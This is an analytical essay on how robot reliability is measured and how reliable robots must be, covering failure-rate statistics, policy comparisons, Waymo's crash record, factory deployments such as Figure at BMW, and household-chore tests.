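Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

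Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

Developers who fix each fault they find still need long tests to show that failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that was repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair helps less.

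Developers can also combine two imperfect systems. Suppose a robot's policy makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours and a separate monitor misses one dangerous movement in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one unstopped dangerous movement in 10 million hours, without a 10-million-hour test. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a policy and a monitor that both rely on cameras could miss the same pane of glass.

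A short test can't show whether two systems fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

Some robots may not need aircraft-level reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because the human activity it replaces also fails fairly often. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they note that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can afford. But a company that claims an extremely low failure rate before its robots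 have run for long needs evidence besides testing, and such evidence has a mixed record. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini called the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "so often wrong".

### Comparing two policies

Most research tests compare two policies to find the better one, and detecting a large difference takes far fewer trials than showing that failures are rare. A standard test needs about 90 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. It needs about 23,500 of each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 99.8% and 99.9%.

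The Toyota study carefully compared policies trained from scratch on one task each with general models that were trained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and then fine-tuned on individual tasks. It used 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, usually 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each policy, task and condition.

On the real robots, the person running the trials didn't know which policy was in control. For each starting arrangement, the team ran every policy once, in random order, before moving on, so a change in the afternoon light would affect all policies about equally. To reset the scene, the operator matched the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended arrangement.

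When Barreiros and colleagues pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned general models did better than the single-task policies, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. Among 16 simulated tasks that the general models had seen in training, the fine-tuned version was significantly better on only three under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed things like lighting, textures and camera positions. Many of these effects were measurable only because the team ran more trials than is normal in robotics, and they warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

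The study's team discovered after finishing the evaluations that it had scaled some of the training data incorrectly, and repeating the real trials would have cost too much. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions. The confidence intervals also apply only to the particular trained models, so retraining with the same method could give a different result. The researchers aimed for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see, rather than trying to show that failures are rare. Even 50 successes in 50 trials on one task would have shown only that the success rate was above 94%.

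Testers can save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but repeated checking is risky with an ordinary statistical test. Each check is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, solve this with an evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

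where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen using earlier trials only. With a stake of 0.5, the score grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every pair and stop at 20. At this stake, eight wins without a loss would be enough.

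Snyder and colleagues applied such tests to Toyota's results from 500 trials of five difficult real-world tasks. An existing sequential test for pass-or-fail results used 376 of the trials. The new test, which also works with partial credit, used 286 when given those scores. Neither test showed which policy was better at installing a bicycle brake rotor, even with all the trials for that task. In another set of real-world results, the new test ranked four policies using 1,420 of about 2,560 trials and identified the worst policy after fewer than 20.

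Stopping a test early doesn't help much with proving that failures are rare, because a robot good enough to pass still has to complete every trial. It does expose bad robots quickly. In a 2,995-trial test, a robot that fails once in 100 tries will, on average, fail within the first 100 trials.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can find some rare failures sooner by creating the conditions that cause them. Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which breaks a glass once in 5,000 dishwasher loads, breaks only wet wine glasses, and these appear in one load in 100. It breaks a glass in one of every 50 loads that contain them. A tester who puts wet wine glasses in every load should see a breakage after about 50 loads instead of 5,000.

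The tester has to suspect that wet wine glasses cause failures, and has to know how often they appear in real kitchens to turn the result into an overall failure rate. Mechanical engineers can often overload a part and infer how it will behave under normal loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no single kind of stress to increase, because its failures usually come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

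Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but it adds doubt about whether the simulator is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main question had become whether to trust the test setup and its verdicts. The Toyota team ran three tasks both in simulation and on real robots, and on two of the tasks every policy did better on the real robot. The simulator's time limit probably explained one of these differences, but the team couldn't explain the other.

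*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) describes a Google DeepMind simulator that searches for unsafe behavior without anyone building a virtual scene by hand. It uses a video-generating model adapted to predict what a robot's four cameras would see as the robot moved. An image editor first adds a hazard to a picture of a real scene. The robot's policy then responds to the generated video as if it were real, and its movements determine the next frames.

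The researchers chose the hazards by having a language model propose ambiguous requests and discard those whose danger was obvious from the words or the picture alone. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told, "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

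They also compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. It had trouble with contact between the robot and small objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos.

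Such a search can prove that a dangerous behavior is possible, which a company can try to fix. It can't show how often the behavior will occur, because nobody knows how often each invented scene will arise in real homes. A search that finds nothing also doesn't show that the robot is safe, because the language model may never have proposed the dangerous scene, or the danger may take longer than eight seconds to develop.

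### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven enough for rare harm to be measured directly. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, that distance takes about 13.5 million hours to drive, more than four times the 3 million hours needed to show a rate below one failure per million hours.

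With this much driving, chance has little effect on the result. If we assume that comparable human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 810 over the same distance, and Waymo about 146. The random error in the 82% reduction would then be about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainties are whether Waymo chose a fair human comparison and whether results from older software still apply to the current cars. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the evidence is far stronger than a success rate from a few dozen trials.

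Even this record is barely long enough to measure the rate of deaths. Traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

A low average crash rate also didn't predict the incidents that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Fortune reports that the state imposed the ban after several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

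Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have changed its injury-crash rate. Several cars entered the same closure, which also shows that failures can cluster in a fleet. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so a thousand cars don't provide a thousand independent tests of an unusual situation. To warn of such problems, a record would need to report freeway miles separately and count driving into a closed construction zone as a failure, even when nobody gets hurt.

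## How reliable are robots in factories and warehouses, and how reliable must they be?

Companies that use learned policies in factories and warehouses report success rates from about 90% to 100%. Whether a rate is good enough depends on how fast the robot works, how much each failure costs and how quickly the robot or a person can fix it. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time may pay for itself at a sewing table, but even 99.9% would be far too low for welding car bodies.

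### Figure 02 at BMW

In 2025, Figure's humanoid robot Figure 02 loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, moving parts from racks or bins to a fixture where conventional robot arms welded them together. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW published matching totals in a press release, Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*.

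Figure tracked cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions. Each cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The targets for each shift were to load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out that Figure published no results for any of the three measures. BMW praised the robot's precision but gave no accuracy rate or intervention count either.

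At three parts per cycle, the published total of 90,000 parts works out to 30,000 cycles, or 240 in each ten-hour shift. A robot with exactly 99% accuracy would fail in an average of 2.4 cycles per shift, or 300 over the whole deployment. If every failure needed a person, only about 9% of shifts would pass without an intervention (0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09). For 90% of shifts to pass without one, the robot would need to succeed in about 99.96% of cycles, or fail only once in roughly 2,300. So the robot could regularly meet both targets only if it did far better than 99% or corrected most of its own mistakes.

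Figure could probably calculate its robots' success rate at the plant, since it mentions "every intervention logged" there. With 30,000 cycles, chance would hardly affect the estimate. If the log showed 300 failed cycles, the confidence interval for the success rate would run only from 98.9% to 99.1%.

The totals don't show whether the robot met the 84-second requirement. Cycles took an average of 150 seconds (1,250 hours divided by 30,000 cycles). At 84 seconds per cycle, the work would have taken 700 hours. The robot may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the welding robots, changing batteries or recovering from failures, and only the time spent waiting would not weaken a claim that it was reliable.

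Several later accounts present the targets as results. *Humanoid Robots Just Built 30,000 BMWs. This Is Real* (2026), a blog post, says the robot consistently met the cycle time, its accuracy exceeded 99% per shift and interventions "trended toward zero". Robozaps, another blog, reports that the robot met the accuracy target, and Live in the Future calls the figure "real, verified". European Business Magazine's *BMW Tests Humanoid Robots on Production Line* says the robots met the cycle time. *Figure 03 at BMW Spartanburg*, a page from the software vendor iFactory, gives a success rate of 98.7%, which would mean about 390 failed cycles and a missed target. Neither Figure's account nor BMW's contains any of these results.

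Figure and BMW also described the scope of the work differently. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for its first customer. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one robot worked at the plant at a time, and only outside production hours. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* that the robot had moved into live production by early April, but that BMW still described a single robot doing one limited chore. Temkin (2025) reported in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* that Adcock had publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the BMW deal.

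The later totals, which a customer confirmed, show that the robot did a substantial amount of work. Months of operation also exposed a weakness that a short demonstration would probably have missed. The forearm was the most common source of hardware failures, partly because of heat, according to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Figure then removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model. Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal", but a robot can put a panel in the wrong place even when its hardware is working.

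BMW has continued to work with Figure, which is indirect evidence that the first robot was useful. In 2026, BMW assigned the newer Figure 03 to logistics work, as described in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. In June, a BMW vice president told reporters that the robots were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

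### What other companies report

In July 2026, the phone and car maker Xiaomi announced results from its own car factory, and TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) summarized them. Rivière and Denain describe claims from Figure and from CATL, a Chinese battery maker. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers Aitu, a sewing-robot developer, and PIABOT, whose robots work in electronics and car-parts factories. The table lists these claims alongside Dyna's napkin run.

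| Company | Task | Reported result | Amount of testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Loading self-tapping nuts | 98%, up from 90.2% four months earlier | Not given | Trials and interventions |
| Xiaomi | Sorting console panels; folding parts bins | 90% on each | Not given | Trials and interventions |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, at human speed | Not given | Trials and duration |
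| Dyna | Folding napkins | 99.4%, or about five failures | Over 850 napkins in 24 hours | Repeat runs |
| Figure | Sorting parcels | About 95% | One hour, uncut | Number of parcels |
| Aitu | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% | Not given | Trials and other fabrics |
| PIABOT | Work at an electronics factory | No errors | 2,283 tasks in eight hours | Results from other shifts |

If Xiaomi's numbers are sound, raising the success rate from 90.2% to 98% removed about four out of five failures. The 98% is hard to judge without a trial count, because its confidence interval would run from 89% to nearly 100% after 50 trials, but from 97% to 99% after 1,000. Xiaomi puts its workers' success rate at about 99%, so the robot fails roughly twice as often. This comparison may be biased in either direction. A worker who drops a nut and picks it up again has probably not failed by the factory's count,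 and it is unclear from the announcement whether the robot's recoveries were treated the same way.

CATL's claim is impressive because the connectors sit on flexible cables, which twist and sag as the robot moves them. But the 99% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each connector or to a whole battery pack. If it applied to each connector and a pack had ten connectors, about one pack in ten would have at least one failure.

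PIABOT's perfect shift looks like the strongest result in the table. By the rule of three, 2,283 tasks without an error imply a failure rate below about one in 760, with 95% confidence. But the company describes the shift as one trial. A robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks would complete a shift this long without an error about one time in ten, so the result would be much weaker evidence if PIABOT had picked it from a dozen shifts.

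In parcel sorting, speed can conflict with reliability. Figure AI's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* measured how fast a robot handled packages relative to the human-controlled demonstrations used to train it, counting any time spent on resets. Playing the policy's movements up to 50% faster increased the number of packages handled, but beyond that the movements became too imprecise, the system needed frequent resets and output fell. Including resets makes this a sensible measure of productivity, but it doesn't give a success rate or compare the robot with warehouse workers. Rivière and Denain estimate that in a one-hour demonstration of the robot, it was about four times slower than an average worker.

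Other companies report how much their robots have done but not how often the robots fail. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage bins for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. The contract is evidence that a customer finds Digit worth paying for, but the total would be the same whether Digit needed help with 100 of those bins or with 5,000. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November review of the field, describes the evidence for humanoids and learned policies in manufacturing as company reports that don't disclose intervention counts.

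Humanoid robots are also less established in factories than company announcements might suggest. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, still describes factory work for its humanoid as a plan, and UBTech showed its robots handling car parts at a trade fair in August 2026. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) cites estimates that 12.8% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing, 4.9% to warehousing and a third to entertainment. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said its robots in car factories do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task.

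### A run with every failure counted

The South Korean robot maker Neuromeka has published a much fuller account of a shorter run. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot on the company's electric-motor production line. For each motor, the robot had to push three flexible cables through holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance and solder them. Workers had done this by hand because the cables and holes varied too much for a scripted robot.

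The robot used learned policies only for the parts of the job that varied. A conventional program set the order of the steps and controlled the predictable movements. When a force sensor under the motor detected that a cable was stuck, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimeters and tried again.

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It completed 322 of 324 cable operations, a success rate of 99.4% with a confidence interval from 97.8% to 99.9%. In both failures, the robot registered the cable as in place too early, and the cable later came loose. The 99.4% is the rate per cable, although the abstract describes it as a product-level pass rate. If the two bad cables were on different motors, 98.1% of the motors were made correctly.

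During the run, the robot averaged 159 seconds per motor when nothing slowed it down, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. Its average over the whole run was 172 seconds, because it slowed or stopped whenever a worker came close. But the workers take a ten-minute break every hour, as Korean law requires, so one of them would have made about 110 motors in the time the robot made 108.

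The larger gain came from freeing the worker for other tasks. One operator had been spending 319 seconds on each motor, including about 163 on soldering. The remaining duties take 156 seconds per motor, so the operator could in principle keep up with a robot that finishes one every 172 seconds. That leaves 16 seconds per motor for loading parts, removing finished motors and fixing failures. If each failure took five minutes to fix, the two in this run would take up an average of less than six seconds per motor. One failure in every 15 motors would take up 20 seconds per motor, and the operator would start to hold up the robot.

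Kim and colleagues tested an employer's robot at that employer's factory for less than one full shift. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds on 99.9% of cables would require it to make about 1,000 motors without a failure, which would take 48 hours. Even so, a reader can work out from their account how often the robot failed, what went wrong and how much work was left for people. A reader can't work these out from the BMW totals, although they cover 240 times as many hours.

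### Warehouse picking

Robots are most reliable at picking items in warehouses. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that commercial systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Their examples include Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves items as different as books and bags of candy in and out of storage at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do.

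The estimate comes from people with practical experience, but it isn't backed by a trial count, and the gap between its two ends is large. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour fails six times an hour at 99% success and about once every 100 minutes at 99.9%.

Much of the success comes from the stable setting and the short task. Vulcan can also call a person for help when it can't handle an item.

Additional software can raise the success rate too. The warehouse-robot company Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model inside conventional software that catches its errors and enforces safety rules. Its chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, told Fortune (2026) that 99.9% reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building". That standard applies to the whole system, so the model alone can be considerably less reliable. If the model succeeded on 97% of picks and the conventional software caught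 and fixed 97% of its failures, the system would reach 99.9%.

Some vendors also count human help as part of the system. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* promises customers "100% operational success" through AI, automatic fallbacks and human support. The promise is reasonable for a customer who wants every order to ship, but it doesn't show how reliable the robot is. A buyer would also need to know how many picks per hour require a person.

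### How much time failures cost

A factory manager can work out the required success rate from the job itself. Let T be the cycle time, f the chance that a cycle fails and R the time it takes to recover. If the station stops during each recovery, the share of its time lost to failures is

fR / (T + fR)

For an 84-second cycle like the one at BMW, the formula gives these losses:

| Success rate per cycle | Time lost if the robot recovers in 10 seconds | Time lost if a person needs 5 minutes |
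|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.24% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 3.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.36% |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 0.04% |

A robot that fails on 2% of cycles but recovers by itself in ten seconds loses less time than one that fails on 0.1% and waits five minutes for a person. Faster recovery can therefore save more time than a tenfold cut in failures, and it may be easier to achieve.

Each station must be more reliable when stations depend on one another. If 50 stations stand in a row with no finished parts stored between them, a stop at one halts them all. If each station succeeds on 99.9% of attempts and recovery takes five minutes, the line loses about 15% of its time. At 99.99%, it loses about 2%. Manufacturers can reduce these losses by keeping a few finished parts between stations. Four parts would keep the next station busy for 5.6 minutes at this pace, long enough to cover one recovery, but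 the robot would then have to work faster than the line to replace them.

### What a failure costs in money

The same success rate can save money at one station and lose it at another. Live in the Future puts the full cost of an American manufacturing worker at $42.53 an hour, or about $425 for a ten-hour shift. Suppose, for simplicity, that a free robot replaces a worker who never made mistakes, and that it runs 240 cycles per shift. The robot breaks even when its failures cost $425 per shift.

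If each failure costs $50, because someone has to straighten a part and restart the robot, the break-even success rate is 96.5%. At $500 per failure, it is 99.65%. If each failure stops a line for five minutes at $1,000 a minute, each one costs $5,000 and the break-even rate is 99.965%. These figures leave out the cost of the robot, which would raise the requirement, and workers' mistakes, which would lower it. Including them would not change the main result that a failure 100 times as expensive has to be 100 times as rare.

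Robots also have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research center at MIT, told reporters that tasks such as sorting parts can often be automated more cheaply, and called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Rivière and Denain expect that for a task that never changes, purpose-built automation will outperform a robot trained on that task alone. A learned policy is easier to justify where parts vary, as Neuromeka's cables did.

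### Failures that nobody notices

A robot that stops and calls for help delays work by a few minutes, but one that continues after a mistake can pass a defective part to the next station, where it may be much more expensive to repair. For example, a worker can adjust a loose panel on a fixture in a moment, but once the panel is welded, someone may have to cut it out or scrap the assembly.

If a robot fails on a share f of parts and an inspection catches a share d of those failures, the share of parts that leave with a defect is f × (1 − d). A robot that succeeds 98% of the time, with an inspection that catches 99% of its failures, sends on 200 defective parts per million. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time with no inspection sends on 1,000. But the first robot fails on 20,000 parts per million, and the failures that inspection catches have to be repaired, so it makes sense only where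 repairs are cheap.

Neuromeka's robot had the advantage of working in a factory that already tested every motor. In these tests, a 2.5-kilogram load pulled on the soldered cables for a minute, and an instrument measured the electrical resistance between them. A robot's own error detection is a poor substitute for such tests, since both failures in that run were mistakes the robot hadn't detected.

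### How many robots one person can look after

Few companies expect their robots to work entirely alone. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for running robot fleets, proposes a "robot factory" where robots do known tasks and people handle the exceptions. The success rate then determines how many robots each person can support.

The table below compares two jobs. In the first, a robot completes 24 cycles an hour, the average at BMW, and each failure takes an attendant five minutes to fix. In the second, a warehouse robot makes 600 picks an hour, and each failure takes a remote operator one minute to fix. The attendant and the operator each spend half their time on failures.

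| Success rate | Failures per ten-hour shift, 24 cycles an hour | Robots per attendant | Failures per ten-hour shift, 600 picks an hour | Robots per remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.8 | 12 | 120 | 2 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 25 | 60 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | 250 | 6 | 50 |

A 99.9% success rate may matter so much in warehouses because the robots there work fast. A robot that attempts more tasks per hour must succeed at a higher rate to need help no more often than a slower one. At 99%, one person would spend half their time helping five picking robots, and much of the saving in labor would disappear.

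The attendant needs the idle half of the shift because failures come at random. In the simplest queueing model, a failed robot waits for its attendant, on average, as long as one repair takes if the attendant is busy half the time. If the company assigns the attendant so many robots that the attendant is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine times as long as a repair, or 45 minutes when repairs take five minutes.

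Some companies report the share of time that a robot runs without help, which is closer to what a buyer needs. Physical Intelligence's model ran a laundry robot autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The other 8% amounts to almost five minutes of help per hour, so one person could look after six robots by spending half their time helping them. Whether each robot's five minutes came as one call or thirty would still matter, because thirty calls an hour from each robot would leave the person little chance to do anything else.

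Robots must be much more reliable to run without an attendant. A robot that works through a 60-hour weekend at 24 cycles an hour completes 1,440 cycles. If its success rate is 99.9% per cycle, it has a 24% chance of finishing the weekend without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a success rate of 99.993%. An interviewee in ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* doubted that unassisted running is "a worthwhile goal in most cases", since robots that people load and unload can already pay for themselves.

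### When 98% is enough and 99.9% is not

A success rate of 98% can be enough when failures cost little and are easy to notice and quick to fix. Aitu's fabric robot is an example. It separates pieces of one type of fabric 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. A failed separation probably leaves two pieces of cloth that a worker can pull apart in seconds. Aitu's own forecast is that the robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, and a 3% failure rate doesn't make that implausible. Even Xiaomi's 90% success rate might be enough for folding empty parts bins, if an unfolded bin can wait until someone passes by.

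A success rate of 99.9% is too low when a product has many chances to fail and the failures are hard to find. At that rate, a car body with 4,000 spot welds would have four bad ones on average. The rate is also too low for a long production line without buffers or for an unattended robot. It is too low for avoiding injuries as well, because a robot that injured someone once in every 1,000 cycles would do so slightly more than once a week on BMW's schedule of 240 cycles per shift and five shifts a week.

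A single job can have both kinds of requirement. At Spartanburg, Figure 03's new task is to pick parts from mixed containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. If it drops a part or can't grip it, it can try again without affecting the line, as long as the trolley leaves on time. If it puts two similar parts in the wrong order, it may not detect the mistake, and a worker on the line will have the wrong part while a car waits. A 98% success rate might be fine for the first kind of failure but far too low for the second, so BMW would need to count them separately.

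## How reliable are robots in homes, and how reliable must they be?

Developers report that their robots complete between about half and 99% of household tasks. The low results come from tests with several kinds of chore, and the 99% comes from folding one garment at a time. Homes are harder for robots than factories because each home has its own furniture, lighting and clutter. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) says the biggest challenge in robotics is working out how to do even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects.

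### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published an unusually detailed test of a humanoid robot doing housework. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its Figure 03 robot, controlled by a new model called Helix 2.5, tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, gives the rules and counts from Figure's write-up, "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization".

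Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the robots were working "without any new training". Figure did not train them on the test homes, but it did fine-tune a separate policy for each chore, using data from other places. It kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of that data. An AI model looked for overlaps, and people checked its work. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use the test results to decide which version to report, so the 56% doesn't come from picking the checkpoint that happened to score best.

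Figure scored the trials strictly, giving no partial credit and counting any safety intervention as a failure. It allowed the robot one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in any position, and messed up the bed.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Success without pretraining on human behavior | Success with it | Implied rate per item |
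|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | Put all 13 to 15 in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% per toy |
| Towels | Fold four and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% per towel |
| Bed | Place two pillows and two duvet corners, and spread the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% per pillow or corner |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

The last column assumes that the items in a trial succeed or fail independently. On that assumption, the robot handled each toy more reliably than each towel, but tidying toys still had the lowest success rate because each trial had about 14 chances to fail. A company that scored every toy separately could have reported a success rate of about 94% for the same runs.

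The comparison in the middle columns is the strongest part of the test. Both sets of policies had the same design and training on the three chores, but the better ones had first learned from Index, a collection of more than 16 million videos that, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people had uploaded through an app. No tested chore made up more than 1.9% of that data. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which should mean that the testers didn't know which policy was in control. Figure's text gives a 9% success rate for the policies without Index, while its chart and the counts give 8%. With either figure, the gap between 35 successes and 237 is too large to be explained by chance.

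If all 420 trials were independent, the confidence interval for the 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each home averaged 14 trials and a low bed or a slippery table could affect several of them.

Figure also reports that its models' errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as it increased the Index data eightfold. The company has committed $3.5 billion to computing power because it expects more data to keep helping. But a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, and Figure compared success rates at only two points, with Index and without it, which isn't enough to show how much more data the robot would need to reach 90%.

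### What Figure still chose

Figure deserves credit for publishing a modest success rate with the counts, the rules and about four hours of video. Few robot companies disclose this much. Two competitors immediately criticized the result. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, co-founder of the home-robot startup Sunday, pointing out that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, welcomed the disclosure but took the 44% failure rate as proof that robots trained by imitation can't generalize.

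Ensslen's conclusion is too strong. A robot that couldn't generalize at all would have done no better in unfamiliar homes with Index than without it. The results show that the skills carried over to new homes often enough to matter scientifically, but too rarely for an owner to rely on them.

The company still chose the chores, the region and the homes. The reporter for 极客公园 thought the 30 homes looked like well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 noted that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. In one of Figure's videos, a person handed the robot the toy basket, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The test also gave the robot one known chore at a time, whereas a household robot would have to notice that the towels were dry and decide whether to fold them before making the bed.

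Figure says that it recorded successes in all 30 homes, which is a good start. But even if those homes were a random sample of Bay Area homes, the result would be compatible with the robot never succeeding in up to one home in ten.

### The older model behind the polished videos

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, after training the older model on data from the place where it would be tested. 爱范儿, 智东西 and 华尔街见闻 all report that the two had comparable success rates and that Helix 2.5 needed half as much data about the task. None gives a number for Helix 02. If "comparable" means within a few points, Helix 02 succeeded roughly 40% to 67% of the time in a place covered by its training data, depending on which chores Figure compared.

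Viewers of Figure's earlier videos would probably have guessed higher. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows the older model tidying a living room, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots resetting a bedroom in under two minutes, including opening doors and hanging up clothes. The same model unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in January 2026.

The videos are consistent with the inferred rate, because a robot that succeeds 56% of the time needs fewer than two takes on average to produce a clean run, and one that succeeds 40% of the time needs two and a half. The inferred rate doesn't apply directly to the bedroom video, which shows two robots doing a longer job, but it is still a better guide to the older model's reliability at housework than any of the videos. Figure published the comparison almost eight months after the dishwasher run.

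The comparison also shows progress. Helix 2.5 did about as well in homes it had never seen as Helix 02 did in familiar settings. This matters because a company that had to collect data in every customer's home could hardly sell robots in large numbers.

### Laundry at 99%

Sunday, Zhao's company, has published a much higher success rate for one chore. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes where it had not been trained, according to Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). The confidence interval, again assuming independent trials, runs from 98.2% to 99.6%.

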